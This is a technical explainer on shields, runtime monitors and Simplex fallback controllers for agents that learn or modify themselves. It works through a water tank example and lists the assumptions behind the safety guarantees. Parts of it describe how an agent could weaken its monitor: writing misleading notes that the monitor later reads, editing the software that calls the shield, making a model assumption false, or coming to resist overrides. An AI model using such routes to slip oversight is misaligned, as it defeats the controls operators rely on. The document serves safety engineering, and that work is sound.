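# Shields and fallback controllers for AI agents that learn or modify themselves after deployment

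## What shields and fallback controllers do, and how a deployed agent can change

A shield stands between an AI agent and its environment and lets through only actions that leave a guaranteed way of staying safe. A fallback controller is a simple, verified controller that takes over when the agent's choices become too risky, and keeps the system in a safe state or returns it to one. Engineers use both because they can prove very little about a large neural network but can often prove something useful about a small program placed next to it. The proof usually covers a fixed list of actions and a fixed description of how the world responds. Many agents, however, change after release. They keep learning, their operators give them new tools, and some edit their own instructions or code.

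### The agent and the two places for a shield

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the current *state* of its *environment* (everything outside the agent that bears on the task) and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the agent infers a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions that usually maximises the reward it can expect (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). For a self-driving car, the state might include speed and position, the actions might include steering and braking, and the policy is how the trained network chooses an action in each state. Learning requires the agent to try actions whose effects it has not yet seen, so accidents can happen during training as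 well as after it.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into this loop. Their shield comes out of a computation that runs before the agent takes its first step. The computation needs a statement of what must never happen and an *environment model*, a deliberately coarse description of how the world can respond to each action. It has to plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge, because past some point no braking will help, although nothing bad has happened yet. The states from which some choice of actions avoids every unsafe state, whatever the modelled environment does, form the *winning region*, and the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the system inside it. (Alshiekh and colleagues work this out for the valve of a hot water tank, the running example from the next section on.)

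The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options at every step, and the agent chooses freely among the rest. In post-posed shielding, the agent proposes an action, and the shield replaces it with a safe one only if the proposal is unsafe.

A preemptive shield needs an agent that can accept a different set of allowed actions at each step. A post-posed shield works even on an agent whose policy is already fixed and that was not designed for a shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The designer must also decide what the agent should learn when the shield overrules a proposal, and can either penalize the rejected action or give it the reward that the substitute earned. With either method, the trained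 agent may still propose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training ends.

### The Simplex architecture

Fallback controllers come from an older line of work in control engineering, where the standard design is the Simplex architecture. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. An "advanced controller", possibly a neural network, normally runs the system but has no safety guarantee. A "baseline controller", the fallback, is simple enough to verify. The *switching rule* hands control to the fallback whenever the system is about to leave the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which that fallback can still keep the system safe.

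*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ground rover whose fallback only brakes, as hard as it can. From speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, and it is recoverable as long as that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. With an illustrative deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a rover needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second and 16 metres from 8 metres per second. The fallback takes over if the agent's next command would carry the rover out of the recoverable region within one time step. In the traditional design, the fallback then kept control permanently. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control to the agent, for instance when a simulation shows no new handover within a set number of steps.

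The rover also shows how a fallback controller differs from a shield. At 8 metres per second and 10 metres from a wall, the rover is outside the recoverable region, because braking alone will not prevent a collision. A sharp turn might, and a shield whose model includes steering could permit it, so the state may well lie in the winning region. Under the same model, the recoverable region is always part of the winning region, and with a crude fallback it can be a small part. However, with a fallback controller, engineers have only one fixed behaviour to verify. Both designs need a *runtime monitor*, a component that observes the running system and reports when a stated condition fails.

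Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) originally intended Simplex to let factories and defence systems replace control software without shutting down, not to guard against neural networks. Their paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a research department that had improved a plant's yield and quality with a minor change to the process. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had taken the whole process down.

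The usual protection of the time, running copies of the software on several computers and letting them vote, did not help. If engineers upgrade one computer of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect; if they upgrade two, a bug in the new version wins the vote. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. Their way out was to stop comparing outputs. A new controller may command something quite different from the old one, provided that the plant stays within stated safety limits. Replacement then goes in stages:

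1. The system starts the new unit alongside the old one.
2. The new unit receives live data and computes its commands, which the system monitors but does not use.
3. The system waits until those commands settle down.
4. It switches the old unit off and the new one on.

Where the plant needed a safety controller, the other programs in the module could communicate only with each other and with that controller, so that it could hold them in a safe state. Sha and colleagues showed all this in a demonstration, not a measured experiment. They balanced an inverted pendulum with a personal computer and invited the audience to edit the controller while it ran, even if the edits introduced bugs. They report that the edits could improve the control but not degrade it. Three years later, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the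 method to a chip-making process, with upgrades introduced "while the system is running".

A changing controller was therefore the first problem that Simplex had to handle, and the same logic applies well to learning agents. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper by Sha, illustrates it with a sorting example. Suppose that engineers have verified a slow sorting program and want to use a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified object that allows items to be reordered but not added, deleted or altered. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program contains, and Sha points out that a human could take the fast program's place.

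Sha also gives the working example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. More recent work uses neural networks as the untrusted component. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested such a system on a pendulum and a rover. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that contain large general-purpose models.

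### The same pattern around language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as refund an order or delete a file. The surrounding software executes these requests, so a natural place for a check that can block them is just before execution. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python tests on the call's arguments and the database state, and treats this kind of blocking as established by earlier systems such as AgentSpec and AEGIS. This literature often uses "policy" for the written rules that the agent must obey, while in reinforcement learning the policy is the agent's own behaviour.

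*MENTOR* (2026) uses both classic placements. Its "token shield" acts while the model is writing a tool's name or arguments, changing the probabilities of the next piece of text to steer the model away from unsafe calls. Its "prompt shield" checks the finished call and returns a verdict and advice to the model as text. This correction is looser than the one from 2017 because the model has to come up with the replacement. *LEANGUARD* (2026) can correct a call in either way, by returning the violated rule with a hint or by searching for a nearby call that the rules allow.

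In tests of *LEANGUARD* with five models from the Qwen family, the unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls and the guarded agents executed none. This is close to what the design is meant to guarantee, but it only measures compliance with the written rules, which may have gaps. On a second benchmark, the success rate of direct prompt injection (planted instructions meant to hijack the agent) fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The remaining attacks presumably used calls that the rules permit.

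Enforcement can also interfere with harmless tasks. In a small experiment in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a shield around a small Llama model kept every episode out of the prohibited state, but it refused 4.6 calls per harmless episode, compared with 2.4 per attacked episode. However, *Reason Less, Verify More* found that blocking can raise task success, because an unnoticed bad write to the database may make the rest of the task impossible.

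Only some of these checks plan ahead as the 2017 shield does. *LEANGUARD*'s rules cover the present state and past events, whereas *MENTOR* tracks the conversation through a game, much as the original shields did. A rule about the past can block a refund if no identity check came first, but on its own it can't detect that a permitted call leads to a dead end three steps later.

### Four kinds of change

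In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey language-model agents that update themselves from their own experience. They divide the parts that can change into the model with its parameters, the memory, the tools and skills, and the workflow, which includes how work is routed among several agents. The agent updates itself in a loop in which it acts, receives feedback, generates candidate changes, selects one and commits it. The researchers stress that one success shows that a change is useful but does not show that it is safe to reuse elsewhere.

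Their classification is based on where a change is stored. Someone who maintains a shield needs to know which part of the safety layer a change affects, so it is useful to distinguish four kinds of change on that basis.

**The policy learns.** The agent chooses differently among the same actions. For example, the neural controller of Phan and colleagues retrains while the fallback is in control. In the sorting example, this is like a new version of the fast program, which the check and the slow program were built to handle.

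**The agent gains tools or actions.** A customer-service agent that could only look up orders receives a tool that pays refunds. This changes the *action interface*, the complete set of actions through which the agent can affect the world, as the shield represents it. In the sorting example, if the fast program could also alter items, it could return a correctly ordered list with the wrong contents, and the check for order would pass it. A new "skill" that only combines existing tool calls adds no action, provided that each call still goes through the shield. The requirement that every action with an effect pass through the shield is called *complete mediation*.

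**The agent rewrites its memory, instructions or code.** For example, a workflow agent turns a successful run into a procedure for later tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that the same content may be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical as a workflow rule. A lasting change that the agent makes to itself is a *self-modification*, and this includes learning in the model's weights when the agent brings it about. If a self-modification only alters which calls the agent proposes, a shield can treat it much like learning. That changes if the agent can edit the wrapper that sends its calls to the shield.

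**The agent affects the monitor's inputs or decisions.** This can happen without any tampering. *MENTOR* uses a second language model to translate task descriptions and tool outputs into the facts that its rules refer to. An agent could in principle change those facts by writing a misleading note and later reading it back through a tool. Direct interference is an older concern. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and Nesti and colleagues run the two in separate virtual machines for that reason. The 1995 three-computer version of Simplex was designed to withstand even an attacker with full administrator rights, as long as the attack stayed within one computer.

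A single event can involve several kinds of change. An agent that writes a script and registers it as a tool has changed both its code and its action interface. If the script can edit log files that the monitor reads, the agent has also gained a way to influence the monitor.

Maderbacher and colleagues state their guarantee for any possible advanced controller, but it assumes that the plant and the available commands stay the same and that the switching rule receives correct information about the state. Engineers who swapped control software in the 1990s could usually keep those conditions fixed, because people chose when to replace the software and what to replace it with. An agent that changes during operation may not keep them fixed, so which guarantees still hold depends on the kind of change.

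## List what the safety guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee is a mathematical result about a model. It holds for the real system only where the model matches that system in the respects the proof relies on. Computing one shield from start to finish shows what those respects are. The hot water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues is small enough to do most of the computation by hand.

### The tank, its rules and its model

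The tank holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inflow valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. The agent sets the valve once a second and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the filling level in a way nobody knows in advance. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

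The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. **G** stands for "at every step" and **X** for "at the next step":

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The second line requires that if a valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. All four rules are *safety specifications*, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it.

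An algorithm translates the rules into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads what happens and enters an error state at the first violation. For the valve, six states are enough, because the automaton only has to track the current setting and whether the valve has kept it for one second, two seconds or long enough.

The environment model is a second automaton. It divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre and lists how the level can move between bands with the valve open or closed. It enters an error state when the real tank does something that the model excludes, such as filling up while the valve is closed. The model leaves out the heater and all probabilities. It must include every sequence of events that the real tank can produce, but it may also include sequences that never occur.

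### Why the limits are 93 and 4 litres

The automaton for the rules treats any level below 1 or above 99 litres as unsafe, which leaves a margin of one litre at each end. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres come in every second and nobody draws any water:

93 + 3 × (2 − 0) = 99

Above 93 litres, the shield therefore forbids opening. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can leave:

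4 − 3 × 1 = 1

Below 4 litres, the shield therefore forbids closing, so an open valve has to stay open until the level is back at 4.

The agent also needs a safe choice once the three seconds are over. It can close the valve at 99 litres to stop the level rising, and open it at 1 litre to stop the level falling, because even the weakest inflow of 1 litre matches the strongest outflow. The same figures imply two more limits that Alshiekh and colleagues do not state. A valve that is free to change may stay open for another second only at 97 litres or less, and closed only at 2 litres or more.

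### Solving the game

The computer finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between two players. The environment chooses any change in level that the model permits, and the system chooses the valve setting. Each position in the game combines a state of the rules automaton with a state of the model. The tank has 6 × 100 = 600 such combinations, plus one position for "a rule has been broken" and one for "the model was wrong", for a total of 602.

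Könighofer and colleagues explain that the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe positions, which it marks as dangerous. It then adds every position from which the environment can force a move to a dangerous one, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until it has none left to add. The remaining positions form the winning region. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game, and for the tank the computation took less than a second.

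Alshiekh and colleagues show a few positions near the bottom of the tank. Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is between 1 and 2 litres. This position is dangerous because keeping the valve closed can take the level below 1 litre, and opening it would break the three-second rule. The position one second earlier, at 2 to 3 litres, is also dangerous because the valve has to stay closed. A second before that, at 3 to 4 litres, the valve was open and could be closed. This position is still in the winning region, since the agent can leave the valve open. The shield has to forbid closing it because the model allows for somebody drawing water, although the tank might survive if nobody did for a moment.

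The rule that an action must keep the system in the winning region fits on one line:

allowed(*g*, *l*) = { *a* ∈ *A* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W* }

Here *g* is the current position, *l* is what the shield observes, *A* is the set of actions, δ gives the next position, and *W* is the winning region.

### What the proof establishes

The shield runs both automata alongside the real tank, so it always tracks the current position in the game. The proof follows this position, which starts in the winning region. From every position there, whatever the environment does next, at least one action leads back into the region, so the shield always has an action to offer. The shield allows only such actions, so the position never leaves the region. Within the region, the rules automaton is never in its error state unless the model's automaton entered its own error state first. A violation can therefore happen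 only after the real environment has done something that the model excludes.

This argument does not depend on the agent's policy. The actions could come from a trained network, a random number generator, or an agent trying to flood the tank.

A second proof shows that the shield is no stricter than it has to be. Each action it blocks would, in at least one environment that fits the model, create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. Anyone who wants a less restrictive shield therefore has to justify a narrower model first.

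The guarantee is independent of the policy only for shields that rule out violations absolutely. Probabilistic shields allow an action if the remaining risk is below a threshold, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on, so their guarantee depends on the policy. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an action that carries a 10% risk each time, where the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. The shield permits the action at every step because the agent could always be careful afterwards, but an agent that takes it all four times runs a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

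### If the model is wrong, the game counts as won

The exception in the proof comes from the way the game defines safe positions:

*F*ᵍ = (*F* × *Q*ₘ) ∪ (*Q* × (*Q*ₘ \ *F*ₘ))

*Q* and *Q*ₘ are the sets of states of the rules automaton and of the model, and *F* and *F*ₘ are the subsets of states without an error. A position is therefore safe if no rule has been broken *or* if the model has turned out to be wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all positions where the model has turned out to be wrong into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins.

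These assumptions are needed because no shield could guarantee safety if the environment could do anything, such as fill the tank within a second. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes the same arrangement as the usual one in the field. The system must meet its guarantees only when the environment meets the assumptions.

If an engineer implemented the construction literally, a single reading that the model excludes would permanently disable the shield's protection. The reading would put the shield in the paradise state. That state belongs to the winning region, and every action taken there leads back to it. By the rule above, the shield would then allow every action, including opening the valve at 98 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues note that such a reading proves the model wrong, but their construction doesn't respond to it. Maintainers should treat entry into the paradise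 state as an alarm and hand control to a fallback controller.

The clause also means that a shield can win by letting the agent make an assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* warns that a system may meet its specification this way, and *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) therefore requires assumptions that the system cannot easily falsify by itself. Suppose that an engineer watches the tank for a year under a cautious agent and adds to the model that the level never exceeds 95 litres, although it was the agent's caution, rather than the tank itself, that kept the level down. (This variation and the later ones with changed figures are illustrations and do not come from Alshiekh and colleagues.) The shield now allows the agent to open the valve at 94 litres and leave it open, because the tank cannot overflow without first passing 95 litres, which violates the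 assumption and so counts as a win for the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues state three assumptions: the environment can be described as a Markov decision process (the standard probabilistic model in reinforcement learning), somebody has built a valid abstraction of it, and the learner can take the shield's state as an input. The last assumption matters for learning but not for safety. The construction also relies on several assumptions that they don't list. In total, six assumptions matter for an agent that changes after deployment.

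### The action set is complete

The system player has two moves, open and close, and the shield checks only those. If the agent can affect the water level in some other way, such as through a second inlet, the proof does not cover the result. The guarantee therefore assumes both that every action passes through the shield (complete mediation) and that the game includes each of those actions with its real effects.

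In computer security, any mechanism that controls access to data must likewise provide complete mediation, and it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. An engineer can check complete mediation for a water tank by counting the pipes. Checking it is much harder for a language-model agent with a command line, because one tool can start any program on the computer.

### The model covers everything the real environment can do

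The safety guarantee is at risk only when the shield's model leaves out something that can happen, so careful designers build the model to exaggerate the danger. For *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields for a simulated car using a model that deliberately overestimated its acceleration and underestimated its brakes. In tests with pedestrians, the car still occasionally reached positions where the shield had no safe action to offer, because the model rounded distances and speeds to a coarse grid. The car never violated the safety rule in these tests, but the guarantee didn't cover it in those positions.

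Building the model remains the hard part. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a Python library that computes a shield and connects it to common training software, but they call building faithful models "a formidable challenge". They generate models automatically only for their own collection of grid worlds, where environment and model match by design, so users must still write models for other environments by hand.

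*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes relying on a fixed model that is assumed to be correct as a key limitation of existing shields. It adds that a wrong model can also make the shield block useful behaviour or keep the agent from ever completing its task.

### The shield reads the true state

The proof assumes that the shield's observations are correct. If the tank's sensor reads 3 litres too low, the shield receives a reading of 93 litres when the tank contains 96. It applies its rule correctly to that reading and allows the valve to open, and the level can reach 102 litres.

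A shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system, the example Könighofer and colleagues give, has recognised the object ahead. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the user writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, except in the grid worlds with generated models. The proof does not cover errors in that function, which have the same effect as a faulty sensor.

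Designers can deal with missing information if they know about it beforehand. Researchers have computed cautious shields for environments that the agent sees only in part, and these shields block some actions that are safe. This helps when a sensor has known blind spots, but not when it reports false values.

### Nobody alters the shield or takes away its authority

In the proof, the shield is a fixed function from positions to permitted actions, and its output is final. The game has no position in which someone has changed the shield, and no action that could change it. This was a reasonable simplification for the tank, because a learning program whose only output is a valve setting cannot edit the shield.

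The shield can also be bypassed or weakened without being edited. An operator may switch it off to get a blocked job done, or the surrounding software may let a proposal through because the shield took too long to respond. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields that deliberately relax their risk threshold as the agent becomes more proficient, to allow more exploration. The agent's measured performance then determines how strict the shield is, so the guarantee also assumes that this measurement is sound.

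### A safe action exists and takes effect in time

For some models the winning region is empty. Suppose up to 2 litres a second can leave the tank, while the open valve still guarantees only 1. The level can fall by a litre every second even with the valve open, so the tank can run dry from any level and no shield exists. So a model can also be too cautious. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements in such cases, if possible, and defining a fallback for whenever the system is outside the winning region.

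Pranger and Könighofer's library has a fallback of this kind built in. If no action meets the risk threshold, the shield offers the least risky actions instead. This is sensible, but the shield still seems to work as usual, so engineers have to log these cases if they want to know when the threshold was not met.

The guarantee depends just as much on timing. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that ignoring delays can cause safety-critical failures. In the tank example, if the level reading is one second old, the shield will let the valve stay open at a reading of 97 litres. The tank may already contain 99 litres, and a second later it may hold 101. To allow for the delay, the shield has to close the valve at any reading above 95.

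Cano Córdoba and colleagues solve the general problem by building the worst-case delay into the game, so that the shield considers every state the system may have reached since the last observation. In their simulations, larger delays made the car brake earlier, and it avoided collisions in all the intersection scenarios they tested. But delays also made the computation much slower. For the pedestrian scenario, it took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The result holds only up to the delay that the designers assumed.

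### The specification names the harms that matter

A shield prevents only what its specification forbids. The tank's rules cover the water level and the valve but not the temperature, so an agent could follow them and still let in cold water whenever people wanted to shower. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent that played the submarine game *Seaquest*. Their two rules specified when the submarine had to surface and when it was not allowed to. Neither rule covers the objects that the submarine must avoid or destroy.

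Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), who introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis*, expected the critical properties of a complex system to be few and relatively easy to specify. This is plausible for the two hardware designs and the set of standard specification patterns they used as evidence. It is less plausible for an agent that handles email, money and code, because many of the harms such an agent can cause depend on context that is hard to express as a formula.

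Some goals also cannot be expressed as safety specifications. "The drone eventually arrives" is one example, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive. A shield can at most keep the drone out of states from which it can no longer arrive, for example by preventing it from draining its battery too early.

### The four kinds of change against the six assumptions

In the table, "holds" means the change does not affect the assumption. "Old gaps may show" means the assumption is as true as before, but the agent may now reach a situation where it was already false. "Can fail" means the change itself can make the assumption false.

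| Assumption | The policy learns | The agent gains tools or actions | The agent rewrites its memory, instructions or code | The agent affects the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action set is complete | Old gaps may show | Can fail: the game lacks the new action | Can fail if new code bypasses the shield | Holds |
| The model covers the environment | Old gaps may show | Can fail: the model lacks the new effects | Old gaps may show | Can fail if engineers refit the model to data that the agent has shaped |
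| The shield reads the true state | Old gaps may show | Can fail if a tool can change the data that the shield reads | Can fail if the shield relies on the agent's memory | Can fail: the inputs may be false |
| The shield stays intact and has the final say | Can fail if the shield loosens as the agent improves | Can fail if a tool reaches the shield's files or permissions | Can fail if the agent can edit the software that calls the shield | Can fail: the agent may sway or overturn decisions |
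| A safe action exists and takes effect in time | Old gaps may show | Can fail if the new effects are irreversible or too fast | Can fail if new code delays commands | Can fail if warnings arrive late |
| The specification names the harms that matter | Old gaps may show | Can fail: new tools bring new kinds of harm | Old gaps may show | Holds |

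## When the agent's policy learns but its actions stay the same

Suppose the water tank's agent has spent a month keeping the level between 40 and 60 litres and then learns that a nearly empty tank costs less to heat. From then on it holds the level just above the lower limit. The shield needs no adjustment, because the proof for the tank holds whatever policy the agent learns.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give this property a precise form. They treat a shield as a function that turns any policy π into a shielded policy *T*(π), and call the shield safe in the strong sense if

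*T*(π) is safe for every policy π.

Their policies may depend on everything that has happened so far in a run. An agent that learns during a run also chooses its next action based on that history, so mathematically it is just another such policy, and the condition already covers it. A worst-case shield, which rules out violations absolutely, therefore remains valid without a new proof, however much the agent learns.

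The month of trouble-free operation, however, is weak evidence that the new policy is safe. Suppose the level sensor has always read 3 litres too high, which did no harm between 40 and 60 litres. At a reading of 4 litres, the shield lets the agent close the valve although the tank holds only 1 litre, and the tank can run dry a second later. The assumption that the shield reads the true state was always false, but this mattered only once the agent had a reason to work near the limit.

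### What the agent learns from an override

A shielded system can be safe while the agent inside it remains unsafe. How unsafe the agent remains depends partly on what it learns when the safety layer replaces its action. Phan and colleagues tested this in 2019 for their Neural Simplex Architecture by training controllers to balance an inverted pendulum. A fallback controller took over whenever an action was *unrecoverable*, meaning it would take the pendulum out of the recoverable region.

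In one version, the learning algorithm recorded the fallback's action in place of the controller's, and the run continued. In the other, it recorded the controller's own action with a large penalty, and the fallback brought the run to a safe end without adding its actions to the training data. After a million time steps of training, each controller ran without the fallback from the same 1,000 starting positions. The controllers trained on the fallback's actions made an unrecoverable choice in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 of 500 steps on average, while those trained with penalties made none. Two learning algorithms gave the same result, and replacing the fallback's actions with random recoverable ones did not help.

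The likely reason is that substitution removes the examples that could teach the controller its choice was bad. The training data record what the fallback did in a dangerous state and how well that worked, so nothing lowers the controller's estimate of the action it proposed. However, the experiment changed two things at once, because the penalized runs also ended at the first mistake. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000.

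A later experiment was less favourable to penalties. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A shield blocked moves that were too likely to end in a collision, and some shields also penalised the agent for each blocked move. The table shows the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged risky play, over 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 with no shield.

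| Training | Wins with the shield | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 919 | 776 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 925 | 741 |

The agent's training made little difference while the shield was on. When the shield was off, every agent that had trained behind one did worse than the agent that had learned from its own collisions, and penalties closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for a move that might cause a collision several steps later is harder to learn from than the collision itself. Wins are an imperfect measure of safety because a snake can also lose by eating its apples too slowly, but the separate count of collisions showed the same pattern for this agent.

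Retraining after deployment can reduce the dependence. In Phan and colleagues' rover study, the controller kept learning, but only while the fallback was driving. During that time, the software simulated one step of the controller's own command and stored the outcome, with a penalty if the command was unrecoverable. The controller could therefore learn from bad commands that the rover never executed.

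The rover started from 10,000 random positions. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and drove for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one update to the controller. Phan and colleagues tested the controller without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. The fallback would have taken over in 100 of these runs before the updates, 79 after 20,000 updates, 43 after 50,000 and 8 after all 70,974. The rover also reached its target in 970 runs, up from 865. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less.

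However, the obstacles stayed in the same places, so some of the improvement may come from learning that particular course. Eight failures in 1,000 runs are also too many to justify removing the fallback. The results were clearer for a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the remaining 9,600.

Dependence on the shield does not weaken the guarantee as long as the shield works. It matters when an operator switches the shield off or a timeout lets a proposal through, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the danger itself. Maintainers who train by substitution should therefore respond to a shield outage by handing control to the fallback, and should not let the agent continue unguarded. (Whether a learner may also come to resist overrides is a separate question, about agents that can influence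 the monitor.)

### A robot that learns from its fallback

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) retrained a controller on a real robot. One co-author, Sha, had worked on the original Simplex. The learning controller, called the student, is first trained in a simulator and then keeps learning on the robot. The fallback, called the teacher, is a controller based on a physical model and is recomputed for the robot's current state within a few hundredths of a second. A coordinator applies the rule for switching between the two.

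The coordinator computes a number, *s*ᵀ*Ps*, from the robot's state *s*. The number is 0 at the target state and 1 at the edge of the safe set (*P* is a matrix that fixes the set's shape). On the robot, the teacher took over when this number reached 0.65, kept control for 10 time steps and then handed it back to the student. Switching at 0.65 lets the teacher act before the robot reaches the edge, and during the 10 steps the teacher brings the robot well inside the safe set before the student tries again.

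While the teacher is in control, its actions replace the student's in the memory the student learns from. A similar substitution failed on the pendulum in 2019, and two differences may explain why this one did not. First, the student's reward drops whenever the robot drifts towards the edge of the safe set, even without an override. Second, the student's output is a learned correction added to a fixed, model-based command. Cao and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered.

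The first test simulated a cart balancing a pole, with friction outside the range used in the student's earlier training. After only two to five episodes of further learning, the system with the teacher stayed within the safe set in every run shown, while the student without a teacher left it whether or not it kept learning. The second test used a four-legged robot that had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second and now had to walk at 0.35. There were limits on its speed, heading, turning rate and body height, and the height had to stay within 12 centimetres of the commanded value. The pre-trained student broke the limits when it ran alone, but with the teacher the robot kept to them from the first episode.

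After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student walked safely with the teacher switched off. This is encouraging for five minutes of learning, but one episode with one robot is too little to estimate a failure rate. Cao and colleagues claim "lifetime safety", whether or not the student ever learns to be safe. This claim assumes that the error in the teacher's physical model changes only gradually with the robot's state, and by no more than a known factor. A patch of ice could violate that assumption regardless of what the student has learned.

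*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) uses the same design for a robot that walks from flat ground onto uneven terrain while following waypoints, but divides the robot's states more explicitly. Near the safety boundary, the student learns from the teacher's actions. Elsewhere, it learns from its own actions, with a reward for performing the task well. This division addresses a drawback Phan and colleagues had pointed out, that a controller trained on the fallback's actions may come to imitate its caution.

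### Small risks at every step

A worst-case shield blocks any action that could lead to harm with even a tiny probability, and in some environments this leaves the agent almost nothing to do. Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk instead, so an agent that keeps taking permitted risks can exceed the overall limit, as in the earlier example of a 10% risk taken four times. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

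risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from *s*′. At every step, the shield compares only the sum with its threshold.

Suppose that the threshold lets the agent take an action with a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the total risk is

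1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. Suppose an early policy takes the risky action only once in 100 steps. Its total risk over the 1,000 steps is about 1%, and its operators may reasonably regard it as safe. If the risky action earns more reward, training will push the agent towards taking it every time. The total risk then rises to 63%, even though the shield, its threshold and its model have not changed.

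*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its shield is limited because it ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. In Pranger and Könighofer's tests, agents using shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% crossed slippery tiles next to lava, and a few still slipped into the lava during training.

A lower threshold helps, but keeping the total risk at 1% over 1,000 steps requires about 0.001% per step. For an agent that runs for months, the shield becomes almost as strict as a worst-case one. A shield can instead track how much risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues describe an "optimistic" version, which measures each action against the safest possible policy and allows only the safest actions once the accumulated risk passes the limit. In their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous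 actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. A "pessimistic" version assumes the worst about what the agent might have done in other circumstances. It is safe, but in practice it permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can avoid this trade-off completely. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a fatal one. The total risk may not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the two states meets the limit, while a policy that chooses it in both is certain to fail. The shield's input includes only the state the agent has reached, not what the agent would have done in the other. To be safe, the shield must therefore block some policies that are within the limit.

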